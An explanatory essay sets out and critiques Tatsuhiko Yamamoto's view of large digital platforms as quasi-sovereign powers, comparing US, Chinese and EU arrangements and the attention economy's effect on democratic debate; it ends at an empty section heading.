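# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on digital platforms as quasi-sovereign powers and on digital constitutionalism

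## Why Yamamoto says platforms hold power like a state's

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (born 1976) is a professor of constitutional law at Keio University Law School in Tokyo. He studies digital platforms such as Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, companies whose online services connect many users and set the rules for what those users see and do. He argues that the largest platforms now hold quasi-sovereign power, meaning they make rules, enforce them and bargain with governments much as a state would. Constitutional law developed to restrain states, so if Yamamoto is right, constitutional lawyers who look only at the state are missing much of the power that affects people's freedom.

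According to his Science Council of Japan profile, Yamamoto chairs a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications working group on the integrity of online information and a Digital Agency study group on international data governance. He also co-directs Keio's X Dignity Center. His main books are *AI and the Constitution*, *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy* and *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"*.

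He and his colleagues have also produced a four-volume series, *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law*, which Keio University Press published in Japanese in 2024 and early 2025. The title alludes to the Book of Job, which pairs two monsters, Behemoth on land and Leviathan in the sea. Thomas Hobbes named the state Leviathan in 1651. In the first volume, *Platforms and States*, Yamamoto, Türk and Kawashima call the giant platforms Behemoth and ask which monster should govern digital space. Hobbes also wrote a *Behemoth*, a history of the English Civil War, and Yamamoto seems to want the association with disorder, since his chapter in the Japanese edition (Yamamoto, Türk and Kawashima, 2025) links chaos in the information space to Hobbes's "state of nature".

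Not every contributor thinks platforms have already become monsters. Lessig (2025), the American scholar of internet law, titled his short piece *How to Prevent Behemoth from Turning into a Monster*. The second volume, which Ishizuka (2024) edited, includes a chapter by a different Yamamoto, Kento, on digital constitutionalism. This is the view that constitutional values should govern digital space, including private companies.

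Yamamoto's fullest statement of the argument for a general audience is a pair of lectures from February 2024. An editor reworked them into prose, so the wording is looser than in a law article. In *Cyber Security and Democracy*, he begins with medieval Europe, where people lived under several powers at once, including the church and feudal lords. The modern state removed these other powers, leaving only the state and the individual. A constitution could then protect freedom and democracy by restraining the state alone.

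Platforms upset this arrangement. A person in Osaka is now both a Japanese national and a platform user, and a government that wants to reach her online often has to get the company's agreement first.

### The contact-tracing app

Yamamoto came to the subject through COCOA, a phone app designed to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. He sat on the Japanese government's expert panel for the app in 2020. The app would work well only if phones could exchange Bluetooth signals in the background. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all phones, had jointly built a system for this, but governments had to accept the companies' conditions to use it.

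Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* (2020) required an app to come from a public health authority or someone acting for it. The terms allowed only one app per country, unless the country took a regional approach or Google agreed otherwise. Developers could not ask for location data or use the app for policing or quarantine enforcement. Apple and Google told reporters that the one-app limit would reduce fragmentation and raise adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines*.

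In Japan, the conditions meant that Code for Japan, the civic-technology group that had started the work, could not continue because it was not a health authority. The project passed to the health ministry, and about a month's work was wasted, according to Inter Press Service. Yamamoto recalls officials being told that Google's and Apple's terms did not allow their plans. Epidemic control is so basic to government that, as he puts it, one could almost say the European state was born from public health.

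At a seminar in March 2022, Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional lawyer at Kyoto University, said that each country should decide democratically how to weigh privacy against public health, but that in this case the platforms had decided. His remarks are reported in *The Debate on "Digital Sovereignty" in Europe* (2023), from Keio's Global Research Institute (KGRI). Yamamoto was more ambivalent at the seminar. He said the companies' limits compromised national sovereignty but also kept state surveillance in check.

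France refused the terms, which proved difficult but possible. Its digital minister, Cédric O, defended a French-made app in the name of "French health and technological sovereignty", as 9to5Mac reported. Apple then declined to enable the French design on its phones, according to VentureBeat's *France tries to salvage failed StopCovid tracing app as cases surge*. By October 2020 only about 1.5 million people, 2.3 per cent of the population, had downloaded the app. France relaunched it, and by March 2021 downloads had reached about 20 per cent of the population, compared with 19 per cent in Germany, which had accepted the Apple and Google system.

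Accepting the companies' terms did not make the Japanese app reliable. Kwon reported in *Japan's COVID-19 Contact Notification App Malfunctions for Over 4 Months* that it had failed to work properly for about 7.7 million of its 24.64 million downloads, all on Android phones, and that the ministry had noticed late. The Digital Agency concedes in *Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 contact-tracing app (COCOA)* that repairs were slow from early on. The government switched off notifications in November 2022. At the roundtable after Yamamoto's lecture, a civil servant said the worst problem had been the government's own lack of digital skill. Some of the companies' leverage came from the state's inability to build the app alone.

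### Seven sources of power

Why can a company dictate terms to a ministry? Yamamoto gives seven answers.

Yamamoto's first reason is the platforms' size and monopoly. Facebook has more than three billion monthly users, and Apple's sales are comparable to the gross domestic product of Israel or Hong Kong. This comparison overstates Apple's size, because GDP counts only the value an economy adds, while sales count the full price of a phone, including parts bought from other companies. Each new user makes a network more useful to the rest, and a 1996 American law helped the companies grow by sparing them most liability for what users post.

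Second, platforms provide infrastructure. Daily life is hard to manage without their services, and people wear the devices or carry them in a pocket, which brings platforms closer to them than any broadcaster ever was.

Yamamoto also says that platforms are ahead of the state in data and technology. When the Japanese government wanted data for its pandemic response in April 2020, Yahoo! Japan set up an outside privacy board and attached conditions to the data it handed over. Yamamoto thinks that in earlier times a company would simply have complied. He expects the gap to widen as platforms learn to read the nervous system, and points to Facebook's 2019 purchase of CTRL-Labs, a start-up whose wristband picks up the electrical signals the brain sends to the hand.

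His fourth source is opacity. Algorithms decide important matters in ways people cannot see, and people obey rules they cannot read, much as medieval laypeople lived by a Bible in Latin. The fifth is global reach, which he illustrates with tax. Under the old international rules, a country could tax a foreign firm only if it had a fixed base there, such as an office or a factory, and online companies hardly need one. Governments agreed on a remedy in 2021, but they did not bring a treaty into force in 2025 as they had hoped.

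Economic and political influence comes sixth. Platforms spend money on lobbying in Washington and recruit officials in Japan. The head of government affairs at Apple's Japanese arm reportedly came from the communications ministry, which Yamamoto advises.

Yamamoto's last reason is that platforms can stir emotion and mobilise what he calls "tribes". Social media companies sell attention, angry users stay longer, and feeds sort them into hostile groups that cross borders. He cites internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021 as evidence that the company knew hatred and anger raised engagement and let it happen. He also says such divisions could cause the nation-state to collapse, which is a much larger claim than the leaked documents can support.

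Oil companies had size, lobbyists and global reach a century ago. If platforms are a new kind of power, it must be because of the other traits on the list: their closeness to users' bodies, their lead in data, their hidden rules and their influence over users' emotions.

Yamamoto added that generative AI had for a while looked like a check on the platforms, but might turn out to be a powerful weapon for them and speed up the concentration of power. Events up to late 2026 partly support his view. Of the three leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI are newcomers, while the third is Google. But the older companies own much of the infrastructure, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each spend at least tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment. Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. Yamamoto had already pointed out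 in 2024 that Microsoft stood behind OpenAI.

### Earlier writers on private sovereignty

Yamamoto builds on earlier writers and readily credits them. In 2012 the American journalist Rebecca MacKinnon described Facebook's managers as friendly young Californians in blue jeans who acted as legislators, judges, jury and police, and she called this private sovereignty. Kristen Eichensehr, a scholar of international law, has since argued that platforms hold a kind of sovereign standing. Kate Klonick, who studies how companies police speech, named them "the New Governors" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2018.

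Two other writers applied the idea to foreign affairs. Elena Chachko argued in 2021 that platforms had taken a "geopolitical turn" after 2016, when critics blamed them for election interference and for hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Facebook hired a former State Department legal adviser and former White House security staff. Chachko distinguishes this from older outsourcing, in which a government controls a mercenary or contractor through a contract, because a platform deals with the government as something closer to an equal and can walk away. Yamamoto repeats the claim that Facebook's security staff of about 40,000 outnumbered the 15,600 diplomats of the United States, though he admits he does not know what those staff do. Facebook's count included its content moderators, so the 40,000 were not the equivalent of a foreign service.

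The political scientist Ian Bremmer pointed to platforms' suspension of President Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The companies made this decision themselves, without a request from any government agency, and used their control of code, servers and rules to carry it out.

Yamamoto adds to these writers' work by asking what happens to constitutional law, which recognises only the state as a governing power, if private bodies also govern.

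### Four confrontations

Yamamoto expects some readers to object that platform power is imaginary. He replies with cases in which a state came into conflict with a platform and, by his account, fared worse, though some of these cases support his argument better than others.

In 2021 Australia was debating a law to make platforms pay publishers for news. Google hinted that it would pull its services out of the country, and Facebook blocked news there for several days in February. The government softened the bill by requiring the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before forcing it into arbitration. Yamamoto fairly describes the companies' actions as a threat against a sovereign state, but his account ends with the amendment. Parliament passed the law that same month, Facebook restored the news, and both companies signed deals to pay Australian publishers. In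 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, and the government responded with plans for a new charge on platforms.

Yamamoto's Japanese example is the lobbying over a 2022 amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act. Legislators planned to require websites and apps to get users' consent before sending their browsing and purchase data to third parties such as advertisers. The Japan Association of New Economy objected, as did the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, whose members include Google, Facebook and Amazon. The final text, in force since June 2023, lets websites and apps notify users or publish the information instead. Yamamoto notes that accounts of the episode conflict. This is his weakest example, because trade associations weaken bills everywhere, and one of these two was Japanese.

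Yamamoto treats two disputes between Apple and the FBI as one. The first followed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, and Apple fought the order, arguing that a back door would endanger every user's privacy. In March 2016, while Barack Obama was president, the government dropped the case because an outside party had opened the phone. The tweet Yamamoto quotes, in which President Trump complained that Apple refused to unlock phones despite the government's help on trade, dates from January 2020 and concerned a different attack, at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Yamamoto is right that Apple never gave in, but the FBI got into the phones without Apple's help both times, and no higher court ever decided whether the government could have compelled the company.

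Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the most serious of the four, since lives depended on it. Ukraine's army used it heavily after the Russian invasion of 2022. Yamamoto says Musk refused further requests on his own authority and that the network was cut repeatedly. However, Kei Wakabayashi, the editor of *Cyber Security and Democracy*, explains in his foreword that in the best-known episode, in autumn 2022, Starlink was already inactive over Crimea when Ukraine asked to use it there, apparently because American sanctions covered the peninsula. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written otherwise and publicly corrected himself. Musk turned down the request to switch the service on and later said he would have agreed had the American government asked.

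The worry remains despite that correction. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, which put part of the arrangement under contract. Even so, Musk's judgement affected where Ukraine's army could communicate for some months.

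### Whether "sovereign" is the right word

In all four confrontations, the companies' power came from withholding something or persuading legislators. Facebook withheld a product, Apple withheld its engineers' help, and Musk withheld a signal. A state can also arrest people, seize property, collect taxes from the unwilling and have its own courts settle the dispute. Apple resisted the FBI by filing papers in a federal court. The East India Company, a private firm with its own army, courts and tax collectors, came far closer to sovereignty than Meta has.

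The United States demonstrated the difference when it acted against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump delayed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed control to a joint venture with mostly American and allied investors. No platform could have done anything comparable to a state. The law was effective against a foreign-owned company and helped keep American digital media in the hands of domestic firms, but it is weaker evidence that the government would be as firm with large American platforms.

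The legal scholar Uta Kohl disputes the idea that states have lost sovereignty. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many states gave platforms sweeping immunities, which handed them control of the network. Kohl calls this bargain self-mutilating, but she sees it as an exercise of territorial sovereignty, which confirmed that states had it. For her, the interesting question is why states made the bargain and whether they can undo it. Yamamoto could accept nearly all of this. A state may grant power lawfully and still find it very hard to take back once its hospitals, schools and armed forces depend on the recipient, and Kohl leaves open whether states can do so.

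The narrower term "functional sovereignty" may fit Yamamoto's evidence better. In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses it to describe companies that take over particular jobs of government, as when Airbnb in effect regulates room rentals in place of a city's housing officials. Contact tracing is a close match, since Apple and Google wrote rules for it that most governments accepted. Yamamoto's more careful phrase, "quasi-sovereign power", means little more than this. His cases do not support his stronger claim that platforms are overtaking the state.

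He has an answer of sorts, which starts with Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Google sat in the front row, a scene that New Left Review's *Fragile Leviathan?* also described. Yamamoto and Kawashima (2025), in *Publication of the Series "Monsterizing Platform Power and Law" (4 Volumes)*, note that much of the press saw once-defiant businessmen kneeling before a head of state. They compare the scene to Rubin's vase, the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces. In the other view of the scene, the executives are steering Trump from their special seats. Pope Leo III's coronation of Charlemagne in 800 is similarly ambiguous, since either man could be seen as the one in charge.

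The seating plan fits both readings, so it is evidence for neither, and Yamamoto and Kawashima do not claim otherwise. But they give a reason to doubt that force settles the question. The state monopolises physical violence, but platforms can reach into users' "hearts" through algorithms and AI. Yamamoto and Kawashima decline to predict which will prevail, and they take the bitter falling-out between Trump and Musk by June 2025 as a warning against confident forecasts. They also raise a third possibility, that the state's power over bodies and the platforms' power over hearts might combine into one super-power. Citizens would then lose whatever protection they get from the rivalry between the two.

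## Three arrangements between states and platforms: the United States, China and the EU

Charlemagne's coronation is part of a longer comparison in which Yamamoto uses the history of medieval kings and the Catholic Church to find ways that states and platforms might coexist. He derives three models from it. Under the concordat model, states and platforms deal with each other by agreement, as kings and popes did. Under the fusion model, the state absorbs the platforms or controls them from behind the scenes. Under the separation model, platforms stay out of political power and the state governs digital space. His main examples are the United States, China and the European Union, although the real arrangements are more mixed than the models.

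### Popes and kings

In 1996 the political scientist Akihiko Tanaka described the world after the Cold War as a "new Middle Ages", because multinational companies and campaign groups were gaining influence alongside states. Yamamoto thinks platforms have started another Middle Ages, and he divides the original into five stages.

Yamamoto calls the first stage recognition. The emperor Constantine tolerated Christianity in 313, and by the end of the century it was Rome's official religion. In the eastern empire the emperor came to dominate the Church, which Yamamoto compares to Xi Jinping's hold over Alibaba and Tencent. In the west neither side could win, so people had to argue about which power was entitled to do what. Yamamoto sees an early form of constitutional theory in those arguments.

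The Church then became dominant. Popes claimed authority over souls, and in 1077 the German king Henry IV stood barefoot in the snow at Canossa to beg the Pope to lift his excommunication. Yamamoto thinks relations between states and platforms today are close to this stage. He mentions a 2023 event linked to the G7 summit, where Japanese ministers debated with American technology companies. The *Asahi Shimbun* wrote of a "G11", adding Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to the seven governments.

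The state counterattacked between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, when Philip IV of France tried to force a pope from office and plague and schism weakened the papacy further. Yamamoto compares this to the EU's series of digital laws. Chaos followed when Luther translated the Bible into German, which Yamamoto likens to making an algorithm transparent, and Europe split into warring confessions. Balance came only after those wars, when the state took charge of the outward, physical world and faith became a personal matter.

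Yamamoto also lists four similarities between platforms and the Church. Platforms have their own law, made of code and algorithms, as the Church had canon law. In 2020 Facebook set up an Oversight Board to hear appeals against its removal of posts and accounts, which Mark Zuckerberg has compared to a supreme court. Platforms also have their own punishment, since losing an account on LINE, Japan's main messaging app, can cut a person off from ordinary life much as excommunication did. They also levy taxes, such as Apple's commission on app sales, which developers call the "Apple tax".

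The last similarity is a low view of human reason. Augustine taught that people should follow God's grace rather than decide for themselves, because Adam's own decision had caused the Fall. Yamamoto thinks platforms have a similarly low view of people, since their business depends on triggering fast reflexes before slower thought begins.

Third Bit's blog post *Big Tech as the Medieval Church* (2026) adds a comparison between the Church's collective punishments and platform suspensions that affect a whole organisation. The Church sometimes punished people who had done nothing wrong to put pressure on their ruler. Facebook's block on Australian news may be a closer match, because it hurt ordinary users during Facebook's dispute with their government.

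Yamamoto says that simply equating platforms with the medieval Church would be far too crude, and he offers his five stages only as a sketch. The comparison seems weakest on reason and courts. The Church wanted people to master their impulses, while a company that sells advertising often benefits when they don't. Medieval clergy could insist on trial in church courts, but Apple has no such privilege. A Japanese competition law, in full effect since December 2025, requires Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones. Apple complied, though it still collects fees.

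### The concordat model and the United States

The best argument for the concordat model is that it recognizes the power platforms already have. The Vatican is tiny, but it has observer status at the United Nations and signs agreements with governments because so many people heed the Pope. Similarly, a government that needs a platform's help can get something quickly by negotiating, while legislation might take years.

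In the United States, the arrangement rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability. Yamamoto compares it to the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the emperor supposedly granted lands to the Pope. Popes used the document to justify their supremacy until scholars exposed it as a forgery. In his view, Section 230 left part of the government of digital space to private companies.

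But Section 230 is a genuine grant. Congress passed it and can repeal it, which makes it closer to the bargain Kohl describes in *The Rule of Platforms* (2026), in which states chose to give away control. Congress has taken some of the grant back. A 2018 law made an exception for sex trafficking, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images posted without consent. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations. Proposals for broader rules on content have repeatedly failed because they conflict with free speech, as the Institute of Geoeconomics explained in *How Democratic States Are Regulating Digital Platforms* (2024).

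Yamamoto's clearest example of a concordat is from July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration to test AI systems before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The agreement set no penalties for breaking these promises. Biden added some binding reporting duties by executive order that October, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

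Federal data policy also places few limits on the companies. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have restricted bulk transfers of sensitive data to China and a few other countries, but they protect Americans from foreign governments far more than from American platforms.

The US government bargains with platforms but also takes them to court. The Institute of Geoeconomics noted that federal agencies had sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple under competition law. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, though he later declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Meta won its case in November 2025.

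Denmark has taken the diplomatic side of the model most literally, appointing an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. Anders Samuelsen, then foreign minister, said that some of these companies were as large as states and that Denmark needed a relationship with them to have any say. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, left in 2020 to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe.

### The fusion model and China

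Yamamoto's Japanese name for the fusion model, *seijō itchi*, is a pun on *seikyō itchi*, the usual phrase for a union of government and religion. He replaces the character for religious teaching with one from the word for information.

Chinese regulators applied this model in November 2020, when they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Regulators also made Tencent give up exclusive music rights. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics, the state also holds "golden shares" in some companies or their subsidiaries, and a stake as small as 1 per cent can give it a veto over certain business decisions.

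A European regulator would approve of some of the rules that came with this campaign. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits what companies may do with people's data. Rules in force since March 2022 let users switch off algorithmic recommendations and require influential services to register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Relations between the state and the companies have meanwhile improved, and in February 2025 Xi invited the founders of Alibaba and Tencent to a public meeting on the private sector. Fusion evidently allows companies to be rich and favoured as long as they accept the state's authority.

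Yamamoto grants that a state with all this data in one place can govern efficiently, at least by a utilitarian measure. At the roundtable after his lecture, a constitutional lawyer said the question of what is wrong with China, if it has achieved the happiness of the greatest number, is a weighty one. Yamamoto objects that such a state tends towards surveillance and limits the rights of minorities. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police data system in Xinjiang flagged residents, most of them Muslims, for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. Censorship affects everyone. According to Web Akashi's *What Is Digital Authoritarianism?* (2026), the police filtering system covered 1,041 terms as of 2015, including "freedom" and "democracy".

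Fusion could also develop outside China. The Web Akashi article favours a definition of digital authoritarianism that includes democracies and companies, and it cites the mass surveillance programmes in the United States and Britain that Edward Snowden revealed. Rolf and Schindler (2025), in *State Platform Capitalism*, argue that state intervention and platform power increasingly reinforce each other in both the United States and China, because each government uses its platforms' reach abroad to compete with the other. A concordat could therefore turn into fusion without a law that formally establishes it.

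By contrast, a specialist in neuroscience and law at the roundtable worried less about a state that sees everything than about one that has no idea what its companies are doing. An employee of a Chinese technology company had once proudly shown this researcher when long-distance lorry drivers set off, where they rested and when they arrived.

### The separation model and the EU

Yamamoto traces the separation model to *laïcité*, the French principle that keeps religion out of government and protects freedom of belief. He dates it to the Revolution, but France reached lasting separation only in 1905. Before that, it put its clergy under state control in 1790, separated church and state briefly in 1795 and signed a concordat with the Pope in 1801. France tried all three of his models in a little over a century, so a country's present arrangement may not be permanent.

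Separation appeals on democratic grounds because voters can remove a legislature and courts can strike down its laws. The EU has accordingly written more rules for platforms than any other democratic power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal ground for using personal data. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest "gatekeeper" companies from favouring their own services or combining data from different services without consent. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others.

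The Digital Services Act deals with what users see. It sets four tiers of duties, the heaviest for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These must assess the risks their services create for elections, children and fundamental rights, submit to independent audits and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act keeps an older rule that hosts are not liable for illegal material users post if they do not know about it or remove it promptly once they do. Companies still make most decisions about posts, but users can appeal and the state supervises how the companies decide.

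The wider aim is digital sovereignty, the idea that a state or the EU should itself control its data, infrastructure and rules. The origin of this idea is awkward for supporters of democracy. Chander writes in *Data Sovereignty* that China pioneered it and that governments from Australia to Zimbabwe now demand it. In 2022 Taiwan released a draft law modelled on the Digital Services Act, then dropped it because people feared for their freedom.

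The EU has found it harder to build digital infrastructure than to write rules. Gaia-X, which France and Germany launched in 2020, was supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies, but it became mainly a set of standards and certificates. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, and they still hold most of the European cloud market. In 2024, Yamamoto called the project's prospects unclear.

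The EU was slow to start enforcing its platform laws. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. That December it imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. Weeks later the American government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The EU is trying to separate platforms from political power, while the United States is using its political power to support them.

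The Commission is also reconsidering how much to regulate. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify its rules. The package would narrow what counts as personal data in some cases and postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as August 2028. Supporters expect it to lower costs for European companies, while privacy groups see it as a retreat. American platforms would also benefit.

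### Who can see a browsing history

The differences are easier to judge in a single case. Suppose a woman reads several web pages about depression one night.

If she lives in the United States, her protection depends largely on which state she lives in and which phone she uses. In 2017 Congress repealed rules that would have required internet providers to get permission before sharing customers' browsing histories. California and some other states let her opt out of the sale of her data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives her. The government can seek a court order for her records, but sometimes it can buy data instead. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released letters in which the National Security Agency confirmed buying records of Americans' internet use without a warrant.

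Some of the strongest limits on tracking in America have come from Apple. Since 2021 it has made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, which Meta expected to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Google spent years planning to block, in Chrome, the cookies that let advertisers follow people around the web, then abandoned the plan, and no legislature voted on either company's decision.

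In China she has real rights against Alibaba. The company needs consent or another legal ground to use her history, and she can turn off recommendations that draw on it. A regulator can also stop the company from misusing it. But she has very little protection from the state. Companies must keep network logs for at least six months and cooperate when the police want data for criminal or national security investigations, and there is no independent court she can ask to stop the police.

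In the EU a website generally needs her consent before it sets tracking cookies, and platforms may not use sensitive data such as her health to target advertising at her. (Japan's notification rule would give her less control.) If a company ignores her refusal, she can complain to a regulator or sue. Meta was fined €200 million for trying to get round the consent requirement by making users either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. It agreed to offer Europeans an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The omnibus would let her browser send her refusal automatically, but it would also remove the consent requirement for some uses that the Commission considers low-risk.

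European law has been less successful at restraining governments that act in secret. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone and can copy its browsing history. The Web Akashi article reports that it was sold to more than forty states, and Hungary and Poland were among the buyers. A woman in Budapest could therefore be well protected from Meta but poorly protected from her own government, which is close to the problem that makes Yamamoto hesitant about the European model.

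### The value of a platform that disobeys

Yamamoto leans towards the concordat model because it already exists, and he thinks constitutional lawyers should work out how states and platforms can check each other within it. He also wonders whether platforms (Behemoth) are really so bad and the state (Leviathan) so trustworthy. But he says he has not settled the matter and may yet conclude that Europe's separation model is better.

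His main example is the suspension of President Trump's accounts in January 2021. He argues that Trump might have been able to prevent it if the American government had kept platforms under tight control. He cites Valentina Golunova, a legal scholar who praised Apple's refusal to help the FBI as a historic act of disobedience. He also points to a 2018 accord in which technology companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks.

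In Myanmar, Facebook restricted the army's posts and suspended military accounts after the coup of February 2021. Yamamoto observes that people in Europe may see platforms as a threat, while people in parts of South-East Asia may see them as an ally of the opposition. People who live under decent governments can easily miss this serious point.

But neither case shows that platforms are a dependable check. The companies suspended Trump when he had less than two weeks left in office and Congress had already confirmed his defeat. They later restored his accounts, and in 2025, with Trump back in power, Meta, X and YouTube paid to settle his lawsuits over the suspensions. In Myanmar, the army blocked Facebook within days of the coup and kept power. Facebook had earlier let hatred of the Rohingya spread there. Yamamoto himself mentions that Facebook removed opposition content in Thailand at the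 military government's request. Platforms disobey governments when it serves their interests, which may be least likely when a government is strong enough to hurt them.

Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor and no ally of Trump, objected to the suspension of his account because she thought legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech. Agreements between ministries and companies make this problem worse because outsiders rarely see them. At the roundtable, the specialist in neuroscience and law noted that citizens can request information from a government, but a company can refuse by calling it a trade secret. Yamamoto accepts part of this objection and wants parliament to oversee such agreements.

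In the same discussion, a constitutional lawyer raised a further drawback of the concordat model. Platforms have to be large to stand up to the state, and that becomes an argument against breaking them up. Citizens would then have to tolerate monopolies for the sake of protection that the companies never promised.

Yamamoto's more recent work emphasizes public control more. In *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science* (2026), he returns to the subject of the Church and warns of "religious wars" that algorithms stir up among users. He calls the companies' influence "pastoral power", the kind a shepherd has over a flock, and proposes a "Constitution for Technology" that would let the public monitor and regulate this power democratically. This proposal fits either the concordat or the separation model, and he still does not say which he would choose.

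## Whether platforms govern individual choice and democratic debate

Yamamoto calls the companies' influence "pastoral", implying that they guide what people think as well as what they can post or buy. Much of his case that platforms are a new kind of power depends on this claim. He argues in steps, starting with the use of a free app and ending with a weaker democracy, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

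### From free services to fast reactions

The argument starts with the attention economy, a business model that captures people's limited time and attention and sells them to advertisers. The economist Herbert Simon anticipated the idea, and Michael Goldhaber popularised the name in 1997. Yamamoto acknowledges that commercial television works the same way. But Japanese broadcasters need a licence and have a legal duty to be politically fair, while anyone with a phone can now compete for viewers without meeting either requirement.

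The company then builds a profile of each user from what she watches, skips and buys. It predicts what will keep her attention, and a recommendation system shows her that content and learns from her response. In *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) use terms from psychology to describe the reflexes that feeds trigger, with automatic System 1 thinking taking the place of deliberate System 2 thinking. The more a feed relies on System 1 to increase views and viewing time, the less room it leaves for the deliberation that democracy needs. Yamamoto admits that even he, who studies these systems, opens TikTok and finds that half an hour has passed.

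Yamamoto thinks false posts and abuse largely follow from this structure. In slides for a communications ministry panel, he compares deleting them one by one to whack-a-mole, since new moles keep appearing until someone changes the soil. As one example, he cites X, which shares advertising revenue with users and where false posts spread after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024.

Yamamoto adopts the term "captive audience" from Tim Wu, an American legal scholar who advised President Biden on competition policy. Lawyers have long used the term for people who cannot get away from a speaker. In Japan, a lawyer sued the city of Osaka over advertisements broadcast inside its trains, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1988. Wu applies the term to people whose feeds are chosen for them. He describes this as a seizure of attention without consent and a threat to liberty of thought.

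The comparison is imperfect because a TikTok user can close the app, while a train passenger can't leave between stations. But leaving a platform for good is harder than closing an app. In Keio University's *The Accelerating Attention Economy and the Future of Social Media* (2025), a roundtable in which Yamamoto did not take part, the social media researcher Tsukasa Tanihara said people in Japan stay on X because their contacts are there and they would have to start from zero elsewhere.

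All this undermines the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that governments need not judge speech because bad ideas will lose to better ones. The theory assumes that listeners compare arguments. Yamamoto says the competition of ideas has become a competition of stimulation, in which posts win by getting clicks. He borrows a comparison from the British journalist Jemima Kelly, who likened social media to the theatre of Dionysus in Athens, with its drunken, riotous crowds, rather than to the agora, where citizens debated.

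In a February 2026 article, Yamamoto asks whether an AI recommendation counts as "speech". He begins with the American scholar David Strauss, whose "persuasion principle" holds that a government may not suppress speech merely because it might persuade people to do something harmful. Strauss based the principle on respect for people's reason, so a feed that bypasses their reason seems to have a weaker claim to protection. But tabloid headlines and campaign songs also bypass reason, so a court would need some way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary vivid speech.

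### The freedom to encounter things

Yamamoto finds a constitutional basis for his worry in a 1989 judgment of Japan's Supreme Court. Lawrence Repeta, an American lawyer, had sued after a Tokyo judge refused to let him take notes at a trial. The court rejected his claim for damages but said judges should normally allow note-taking. It reasoned that people need the freedom to encounter varied opinions, knowledge and information, both to develop as individuals and to take part in a democratic society.

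Yamamoto adds that the Japanese state has long supported this freedom in practice. It exempts newspapers from the usual ban on fixing retail prices, gives periodicals cheap postage, and regulates broadcasting and election campaigns. Journalists who tell him the state should stay out of the media overlook this support. But the *Repeta* judgment concerned what a judge may forbid, and extending it to a private company requires a further argument.

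Yamamoto uses his own career as an example of what personalisation might take away. As a student of constitutional law, he came across a book on genetics in a shop and later wrote his master's thesis on genetic privacy, which annoyed his supervisor. A feed based on his reading history would probably never have shown him the book.

The thesis also led him to think about probability. An insurer could raise someone's premium because a gene gives her a certain chance of developing cancer, even though she is well and may stay well. Yamamoto takes the phrase "prison of probability" from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet governance, and extends it to feeds, where a person classed as unlikely to care about something may never get the chance to find out whether she does.

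How far feeds confine people varies by platform. According to Tanihara, TikTok follows a user's tastes so closely that it can shut out even popular trends, while about half the posts in X's "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. He cites reports that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards more moderate videos. Partisan viewing on YouTube begins with people's own choices, which the algorithm then learns from. Tanihara calls this "complicity" between the algorithm and the user.

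### Elections, a shared public and independence

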